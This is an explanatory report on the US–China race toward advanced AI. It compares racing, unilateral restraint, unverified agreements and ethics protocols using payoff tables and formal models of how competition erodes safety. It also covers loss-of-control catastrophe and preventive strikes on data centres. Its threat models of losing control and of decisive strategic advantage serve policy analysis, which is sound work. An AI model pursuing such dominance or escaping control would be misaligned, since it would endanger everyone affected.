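# Racing to build advanced AI first: the risks, and how unilateral restraint, unverified agreements and ethics protocols compare

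## The choice facing rival states

In an AI race, each side bases most of its decisions about AI on the aim of reaching some capability before a rival. Both companies and states can race in this way. The United States and China matter most among states, since they lead the field. Each has reason to fear that the other will reach far more capable AI first, and also to fear what could go wrong if both hurry. A government in that position can develop AI as fast as possible, hold its own developers back, exchange promises with its rival, or publish rules for its own conduct and commit to keeping them.

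### What the race is for

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a state as racing only when it acts on frontier AI mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. They define AGI as AI that pursues complex goals over long periods and at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A country is not racing in this sense if its AI industry is growing because customers want the products, however fast that growth is. A racing country's priorities are to avoid rules and voluntary limits that might slow its own developers and to slow its rival's developers.

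The goal may be any transformative AI, not only AGI. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy or the balance of military power on a very large scale. The term covers AGI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and any narrower system that turns out to be powerful enough.

Coming second is frightening because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in 2014, literally meant the power to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the usual argument that AI could provide this power. AGI would automate most labour, large groups of AGI systems would together speed up economic and technical progress, and the resulting economic and technical superiority would lead to military superiority. They also point out that a race needs a finish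 line, which a decisive advantage would supply. There is no "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. If a lead in AI is more like a lead in GDP, the loser can catch up in time and has much less to fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain complete domination, though many advocates of racing take it for granted.

The other fear is catastrophe, meaning loss of control over AI or an AI-related disaster of comparable scale. Writers set different thresholds for catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set theirs at 100 million deaths or something morally comparable, and they include wars that an AI race might provoke.

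### What each course asks of a government

A government that races without restraint puts growing resources behind its developers and treats safety as secondary to building advanced AI first. It also acts abroad to hold its rival back, since any delay to the rival counts as progress. Racing is attractive largely because a government can do it without anyone else's consent.

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping one's own AI development without a matching commitment from the rival. It too needs no foreign consent, but a government must tell its own companies to wait while foreign companies carry on. The economist Li Gan examines several milder forms than a full stop: a ceiling on the monthly risk that developers may run, a minimum share of computing power for safety research, and a pause in building stronger models during which safety research continues. Each reduces any lead the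 country has.

With an unverified agreement, both governments promise restraint and neither can check whether the other complies. The terms can be concrete. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a treaty between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, with the cap rising in steps once the parties meet agreed conditions. Finke assumes that no signatory can shut down another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. That incentive is already weak, and it is weaker without any means of checking, because a violation damages a state's reputation only if somebody finds out. Verification, the gathering of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, would provide the missing check, though it has drawbacks.

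An ethics protocol requires the least of a state. It is a published set of principles or safety procedures that a state, an armed force or a company says it will follow, usually without outside enforcement. A protocol mostly governs how AI is developed and used, so a government could adopt one on its own and follow it fully without slowing down or leaving the race.

### The United States and China in late 2026

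American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks models on a single capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. Those figures end in December 2025, and estimates have fluctuated since.

In the spring and summer of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be closing. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. NDTV then reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading Anthropic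 and OpenAI models in one comparison of front-end coding. Axios (2026) covered the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*.

A model can top a public leaderboard and still be well behind on work of military interest, such as hacking. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got to step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20.

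Estimates from autumn 2026 of the gap between American and Chinese AI seem to conflict. In October, a report in the state press, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. The newest figure comes from an index kept by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. In early December its top ten models were all American, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The difference was 4 points in January. Some of that widening reflects a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for AI agents. But the last six points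 opened up in little more than a month, during which the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

The gap has probably grown since the summer, though not evenly across fields. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint November report that the United States can no longer count on a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a lag of around five months, but a lead of that length may not be very reassuring in cybersecurity.

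In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap for a government considering a slowdown is the one that would remain afterward, not today's. Part of China's capability is homegrown, but part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the American frontier advanced more slowly, China would have less to draw on.

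The United States and China also differ in how many companies build advanced models and how openly they release them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which mostly keep their models proprietary. China has dozens of developers, many of which release open weights. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul writes about competitiveness, but these differences also affect how easily each government could restrain development. Washington could slow the frontier by binding a handful of companies, while Beijing would have to bind dozens. Neither government could recall a model that people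 around the world have already downloaded.

The US government has openly declared that it aims to win the AI race. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". China's stated emphasis is different. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, which is a rival's account and reads the policy as an attempt to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Gul finds China more concerned with practical applications and with spreading AI through its economy than with pursuing AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to Beijing's policy focus and partly to the constraints on Chinese industry. Analysts dispute whether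 any of this amounts to racing in the strict sense. But both countries kept building more powerful models through 2026 while voicing worries about them, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### A running example

A small table of payoffs makes the four courses easier to compare. The one used here comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of what it would take to sustain a pause in frontier AI. Two countries each choose to pause their work on more capable AI or to advance it. The inputs are the same for both:

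- Survival is worth 1 to each country.
- Strategic control is worth a further 4. The countries split it equally, 2 each, if they make the same choice. If only one advances, it takes all 4.
- The probability of catastrophe, which for Gan is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, is 0.1 if nobody advances, 0.2 if one country does and 0.4 if both do. A catastrophe wipes out the value of survival and of control for both countries.
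- Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

A country's payoff is the total value of what it holds if it survives, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost. When both countries pause, each holds 1 for survival and 2 for its half of control, for a total of 3. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 2.7, and subtracting the 0.2 cost of pausing leaves 2.5. The same calculation gives the payoffs in the other three cases.

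| What the country and its rival do | Value if no catastrophe | Chance of no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = **2.5** |
| It advances, the rival pauses | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = **3.2** |
| Both advance | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = **1.0** |
| It pauses, the rival advances | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = **0.6** |

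In the last row, the country that pauses alone still runs the same 0.2 risk as the country that advances, because the advancing country's AI can cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of survival everywhere. The pausing country also gets no share of control.

These numbers are assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the remaining inputs illustrative. The probabilities are not forecasts. In Gan's separate simulation of a fast AI takeoff, which also rests on assumed inputs, a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, twice the figure in the table. The example lets readers compare the options under the same assumptions.

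### Three games

Here are the same payoffs set out as a choice, with the first country's payoff written first.

| | Second country pauses | Second country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **First country pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **First country advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the second country pauses, the first gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the second advances, the first gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The first country should therefore advance in either case. The second country has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Each country loses 1.5, of which 0.9 is the extra risk of catastrophe and 0.6 is money and effort that neither needed to spend.

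Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of its four payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the same game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and warn against reading anything into the numbers beyond their ranking. They present it as how advocates of racing see the situation, and they reject that view. Much of the argument over AI races is about how to rank the payoffs, and fairly small changes to the inputs can produce a different game.

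Suppose one country advancing alone is as dangerous as two, so that the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 in either case. Advancing alone now yields 0.6 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Pausing alone yields 0.4. The best reply to a rival that pauses is now to pause, while the best reply to a rival that advances is still to advance. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Under Gan's formulas, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk from a single advancing country passes 0.34.

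A trust dilemma is a better position, since neither country wants to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word. But pausing still requires a lot of confidence in the rival. With these payoffs, a country that pauses loses 0.6 compared with racing if its rival races, and gains only 0.3 if its rival also pauses. Pausing is therefore the better bet only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause too.

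The game becomes chicken when mutual racing, rather than pausing alone, is the worst outcome. With the original inputs, this happens if the probability of catastrophe when both advance rises above about 0.53. At 0.6, for example, mutual racing is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.8, or 0.4, compared with 0.6 for pausing alone. Each country would still prefer to advance while the other pauses, but a country convinced that its rival will advance regardless does better to pause. Each therefore gains by persuading the other that it will never stop, and the danger is that both try this and neither yields.

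| Game | Order of payoffs, best to worst | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | advance alone, both pause, both advance, pause alone | advance | advance |
| Trust dilemma | both pause, advance alone, both advance, pause alone | pause | advance |
| Chicken | advance alone, both pause, pause alone, both advance | advance | pause |

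Gan simulates a risk of 80 percent, far beyond that tipping point. At that level, Gan finds, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance. The two worst payoffs in chicken are ranked the same way, since yielding alone is better than neither side yielding.

Making mutual restraint safer cannot change the game in the same way. Even if a joint pause carried no risk of catastrophe, its payoff would be 2.8, still below the 3.2 from advancing alone. The value of control matters far more. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while control is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as survival. Between 2 and 2.7 times, the game is chicken. Below 2, each country does better to pause whatever its rival does, so there is no dilemma.

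## How competition leads developers to cut safety

The running example takes the probability of catastrophe as given, so it does not explain why developers who all fear a catastrophe would work in ways that make one more likely. The usual explanation is a trade-off between speed and safety. Testing a model, studying how it behaves and waiting for better safety methods all take time, staff and computing power that could go into building the next model. A developer without rivals loses only time by taking these precautions, but in a race they also lower its chance of winning, while the harm from skipping them falls on everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that striving to reach AGI first would start a race to the bottom in both safety practices and the rules that govern them.

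Researchers have built several formal models of this trade-off, and in all of them rivalry usually makes developers less careful. The models differ on how much less careful, and on whether rivals become safer or more reckless when they can see each other's progress.

### The Armstrong model

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any safety a team adds lowers its score by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, whatever the losers' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster for every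 team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with enmity set at 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and know each other's strength. The stronger team wants to be careful and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.3. The weaker team can beat that score with any safety level below 0.6. Because losing is worth nothing to it, it accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster to win. The stronger team then has to cut its own safety to regain the lead, the weaker team cuts again, and this continues until the stronger team's safety level is down to 0.3. Its score is then 0.9, which the weaker team could match only by dropping all precautions, making disaster certain. The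 stronger team wins, as it would have if both teams had been completely safe, but now with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the weaker team gets some value from a safe victory by its rival, and it stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. In general, if the leader's safety is *s* and the gap in capability is Δ, overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to the weaker team and conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to the maximum of 1.

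### Teams, enmity and information

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives an overall probability of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out formulas for three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. With µ set at 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
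|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table. In the last column, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. In the first column, it is because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to fear from its own carelessness than a team with an even chance. More teams can lower the risk when µ is high. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

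A high µ also makes the race safer in general, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. When µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions. The technology largely determines µ, so Armstrong and colleagues see more hope in reducing enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses another method, in which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits. If enmity is 1 and the winner must give half its prize to causes that every team values as much as winning, the teams behave as if enmity were 0.5. In the table, this lowers the risk with two fully informed teams from 52 to 30 percent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company winning such a prize might also gain the power to break its promise.

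Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, while one that also knows its rivals' capabilities cuts safety if the race is close. At high enmity, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own, and the difference grows with µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 6, the risk is about 4 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 16 percent if both know everything. The risk is lower in the first case because a weak team's decision to cut safety determines the outcome only if the other team is weak too, which is much rarer than the two teams being close.

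### When a lead settles the race

In the Armstrong model, whoever has even the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a state with a given lead in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when leads are more decisive, because cutting safety then improves a state's odds by more.

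This change partly reverses the warning about information. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to get ahead. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little from sacrificing safety, so openness makes the race safer on balance. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but no real government or company knows so little.

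Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each state chooses only 55 percent as much safety as before (unless it would otherwise have been completely safe). Each benefits from the other's precautions and relies on the other to take them. This version is probably closer to AI, where the developer in second place also trains and runs powerful models.

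The gap between rivals also matters if they can wait for safer methods before using a technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a laggard that is very hostile and not far behind is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance to overtake the leader. The shared risk falls if that laggard catches up, so a lead of a few months between very hostile rivals could be more dangerous than no lead.

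### Danger that builds up over months

In the Armstrong model, a developer takes its risk all at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead spreads the risk over a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. At full speed, half goes to research into stronger models and 5 percent to safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

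Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it mounts up with every month that passes. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it mounts up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × *e*^(−*S*)

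*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month at the normal level of safety research. A year of this research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but spends longer there. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which lasts only about three months.

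Three laboratories then compete. If a catastrophe occurs at any of them, all three lose everything they have at stake. Otherwise, each keeps a business of some value and one also wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Gan compares this race with a common rule that binds every laboratory to the single research share that maximises their combined payoff.

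| Safety research at 5 percent | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If every laboratory devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 53.6 percent under racing and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

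Racing laboratories refuse delays that would make all of them safer. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole takeoff, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower that total by about 0.083. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total by just 0.0025, which is enough to make up for receiving the payoff later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction 33 times as large, or about 0.083. Of this, 0.075 makes up for a lower chance of winning the prize, 0.005 is needed because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.0025 compensates for the wait.

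The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Gan removes it first, which closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, that average drops to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

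The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treating 75 percent as the upper end of a range. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, and Gan sets the strength of competition to the level that makes laboratories choose it. The model is therefore not evidence that competition will produce an 18-month takeoff. It estimates how much more slowly the same laboratories would go if they chose their pace together. That estimate is fairly stable. With a 36-month full-speed takeoff, the common rule stretches the period to 84 months and lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

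For some inputs, no strength of contest makes laboratories settle on the 50 percent share:

- When the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, Gan can only keep the contest at its original strength, and laboratories then race even harder, putting 95 percent of their computing power into research.
- When the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the uncounted hazard push laboratories past 50 percent without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, have medians of 5 to 10 percent, although they do not ask about a takeoff this fast.
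- The fit also fails if the risk would still be above about 49 percent after a year's pause, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

### More laboratories

With two laboratories instead of three, the race in Gan's model lasts 27.7 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four, it lasts 14.6 months and the risk is 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) get a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety.

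They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer because firms can spend on both speed and safety, but above that number it adds to the danger. Rationing computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few firms. By the same logic, China's many developers would be more reckless than America's few, but only if many of the Chinese developers have a real chance of reaching AGI first.

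A single firm can help by being more cautious, though the two models differ on how much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm convincingly commits to greater caution. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories drops to the common-rule pace alone, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what it would be if all three were bound to that pace.

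### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps to it. Whether rivals could instead adjust to each other became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government making them. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the leader moves further past the threshold. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

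When the hazard is low, pacing cannot last because each firm makes more money by racing forever, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is in a middle range, the firms face the trust dilemma from the earlier payoff tables, in which each paces if it expects its rival to pace and races if it expects its rival to race. When the hazard is high, permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

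The middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival advances. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples these values are 0.5, 2 and 1, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1.0, and the hazard of 0.9 falls inside it. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but this 1.5 percent difference is enough to stop the leader from slowing down first. The range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so mistrust matters more when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits faster.

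These firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to everyone else. They think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model governments.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, the opposite of what the Armstrong model suggests at high enmity. When firms keep new models hidden for a time before release, pacing survives in the middle range only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The two results conflict because teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much to gamble. Firms that choose repeatedly can use it to detect cheating and retaliate, which gives them a reason not to cheat.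 Governments that make decisions over several years are closer to these firms.

Sharing discoveries has a stronger effect than revealing progress. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would add to a hazard that all of them faced in full. The laboratories would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, even without one. Actual open releases, however, come late and are incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

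### Safety advances and faster racing

Better safety methods reduce the danger of any given action, but they can also encourage bolder actions, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, this effect can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. States that would have kept to a weaker version may decide that the stronger one is now worth the risk.

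In Gan's model, better safety research still lowers the risk, but by less because laboratories respond by racing faster. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety has a similar effect, because the laboratories put all the rest into research and leave none for customers. Gan therefore expects the safety audits that six companies accepted in September 2026 to lower risk without slowing the race.

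Fudenberg and Koh show that a safety advance encourages racing if it makes running ahead of the safety threshold less dangerous, but encourages pacing if it makes the threshold rise faster, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. So there is a good theoretical case that racing offsets some safety gains, but the percentages come from assumed inputs and don't justify subtracting a third from the value of real safety research.

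### Whether slowing down prolongs the danger

One objection is that delay also has risks. If dangerous models are already in use, slower progress means living with them for longer before better ones can help make AI safe. Gan's equation includes this risk as state hazard, which accumulates every month. The argument for delay depends on safety knowledge growing in the extra time. Without that growth, slowing down would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories.

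Under Gan's main assumptions, developers who wait learn enough to outweigh the risk from longer exposure. At racing speed, an extra month reduces total hazard by about 0.108 through better knowledge and increases it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so an extra month of exposure adds 0.064 and the net benefit of waiting falls by almost half.

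A pause is safer early in the takeoff than late. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start carries a risk of less than 2 percent, because models are not yet very dangerous, and cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. The overall risk falls from 75 to 40 percent. This is not evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the rate of safety learning to produce the 40 percent figure, which also comes from the AI Futures Project. A pause at a higher capability level exposes everyone to more state hazard while it lasts. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms a little above the safety threshold do better to wait for it to catch up, but firms far above it prefer to keep racing because the wait would be too long and risky. The objection is therefore a reason to slow down early, and it is strongest against a slowdown that begins after developers have built something they cannot control.

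It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends. Gan assumes this too, reasoning that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continued, hurrying would only bring developers to a more dangerous level with less knowledge.

### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with how governments behaved in earlier technology races. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would win a race, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed that a determined effort would succeed. The Manhattan Project absorbed 0.4 percent of US GDP by 1944. It went ahead with the first test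 even though some of its physicists still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility that Edward Teller had raised and their calculations had shown to be improbable. This fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive, though open publication is a poor measure of how safely anyone was working.

Four other cases bear on information and the size of the gap:

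| | Rivals close together | Laggard far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa builds nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and no rival races to match it | The United States wrongly believes it is far behind in missiles and builds them rapidly |
| **Capabilities visible** | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurries a satellite into orbit within four months | Argentina, Brazil and most other states without nuclear weapons do not try to catch up |

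The cases match the model, but they are a weak test of it because there is only one in each cell, and each was picked to illustrate the model. The missile case also fits less well than it first appears, because mistaken fear may have started the US build-up but cannot explain why it continued. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. It still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

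Mistaken fear also helped drive the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A government can cut corners to beat a rival that is not close behind, or not racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger now. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that an American race could provoke it to do so.

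## How a race can lead to war, sabotage or concentrated power

An AI race would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted. A country that expected to lose might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished. Whoever controlled the winning AI might use it to take power at home. A government afraid of coming second could also deploy an AI it knew to be unsafe.

### Why the country behind might attack

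A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Karl Mueller calls it the path to conflict most relevant to an AI race in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection.

To choose war or sabotage, a government would first have to expect its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that American advocates of racing have given China and Russia good reason to expect this. Dario Amodei, for instance, has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

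The leading country could promise to use its power gently, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had won. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Its designers thought these countries would feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected their independence once the winner deployed its AI.

The country behind would also have little time. It would have to attack before its rival finishes, because it could not resist a decisive advantage afterward. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out a fairly stable nuclear balance, but Miles Brundage warns that with AI the point of no return could be, or appear to be, only weeks or months away.

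Finally, the government would have to believe that it could keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, betting that its rival would not start a full nuclear exchange in response. Mueller also lists power supplies, AI models and AI researchers as possible targets.

In the running example, the country that is behind might accept a large risk of war to stop its rival. If it pauses while its rival advances, it gets 0.6, compared with 2.5 if both pause. Suppose an attack would always force the rival back to a pause, but might start a war that destroyed everything both countries had at stake. The attacker's payoff from that war would be −0.2, which is what it loses by pausing. It would do better to attack if the chance of war was below 70 percent. Real leaders would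 probably consider a nuclear war far worse. If they valued it at −10, they would attack only if the chance of war was below about 15 percent.

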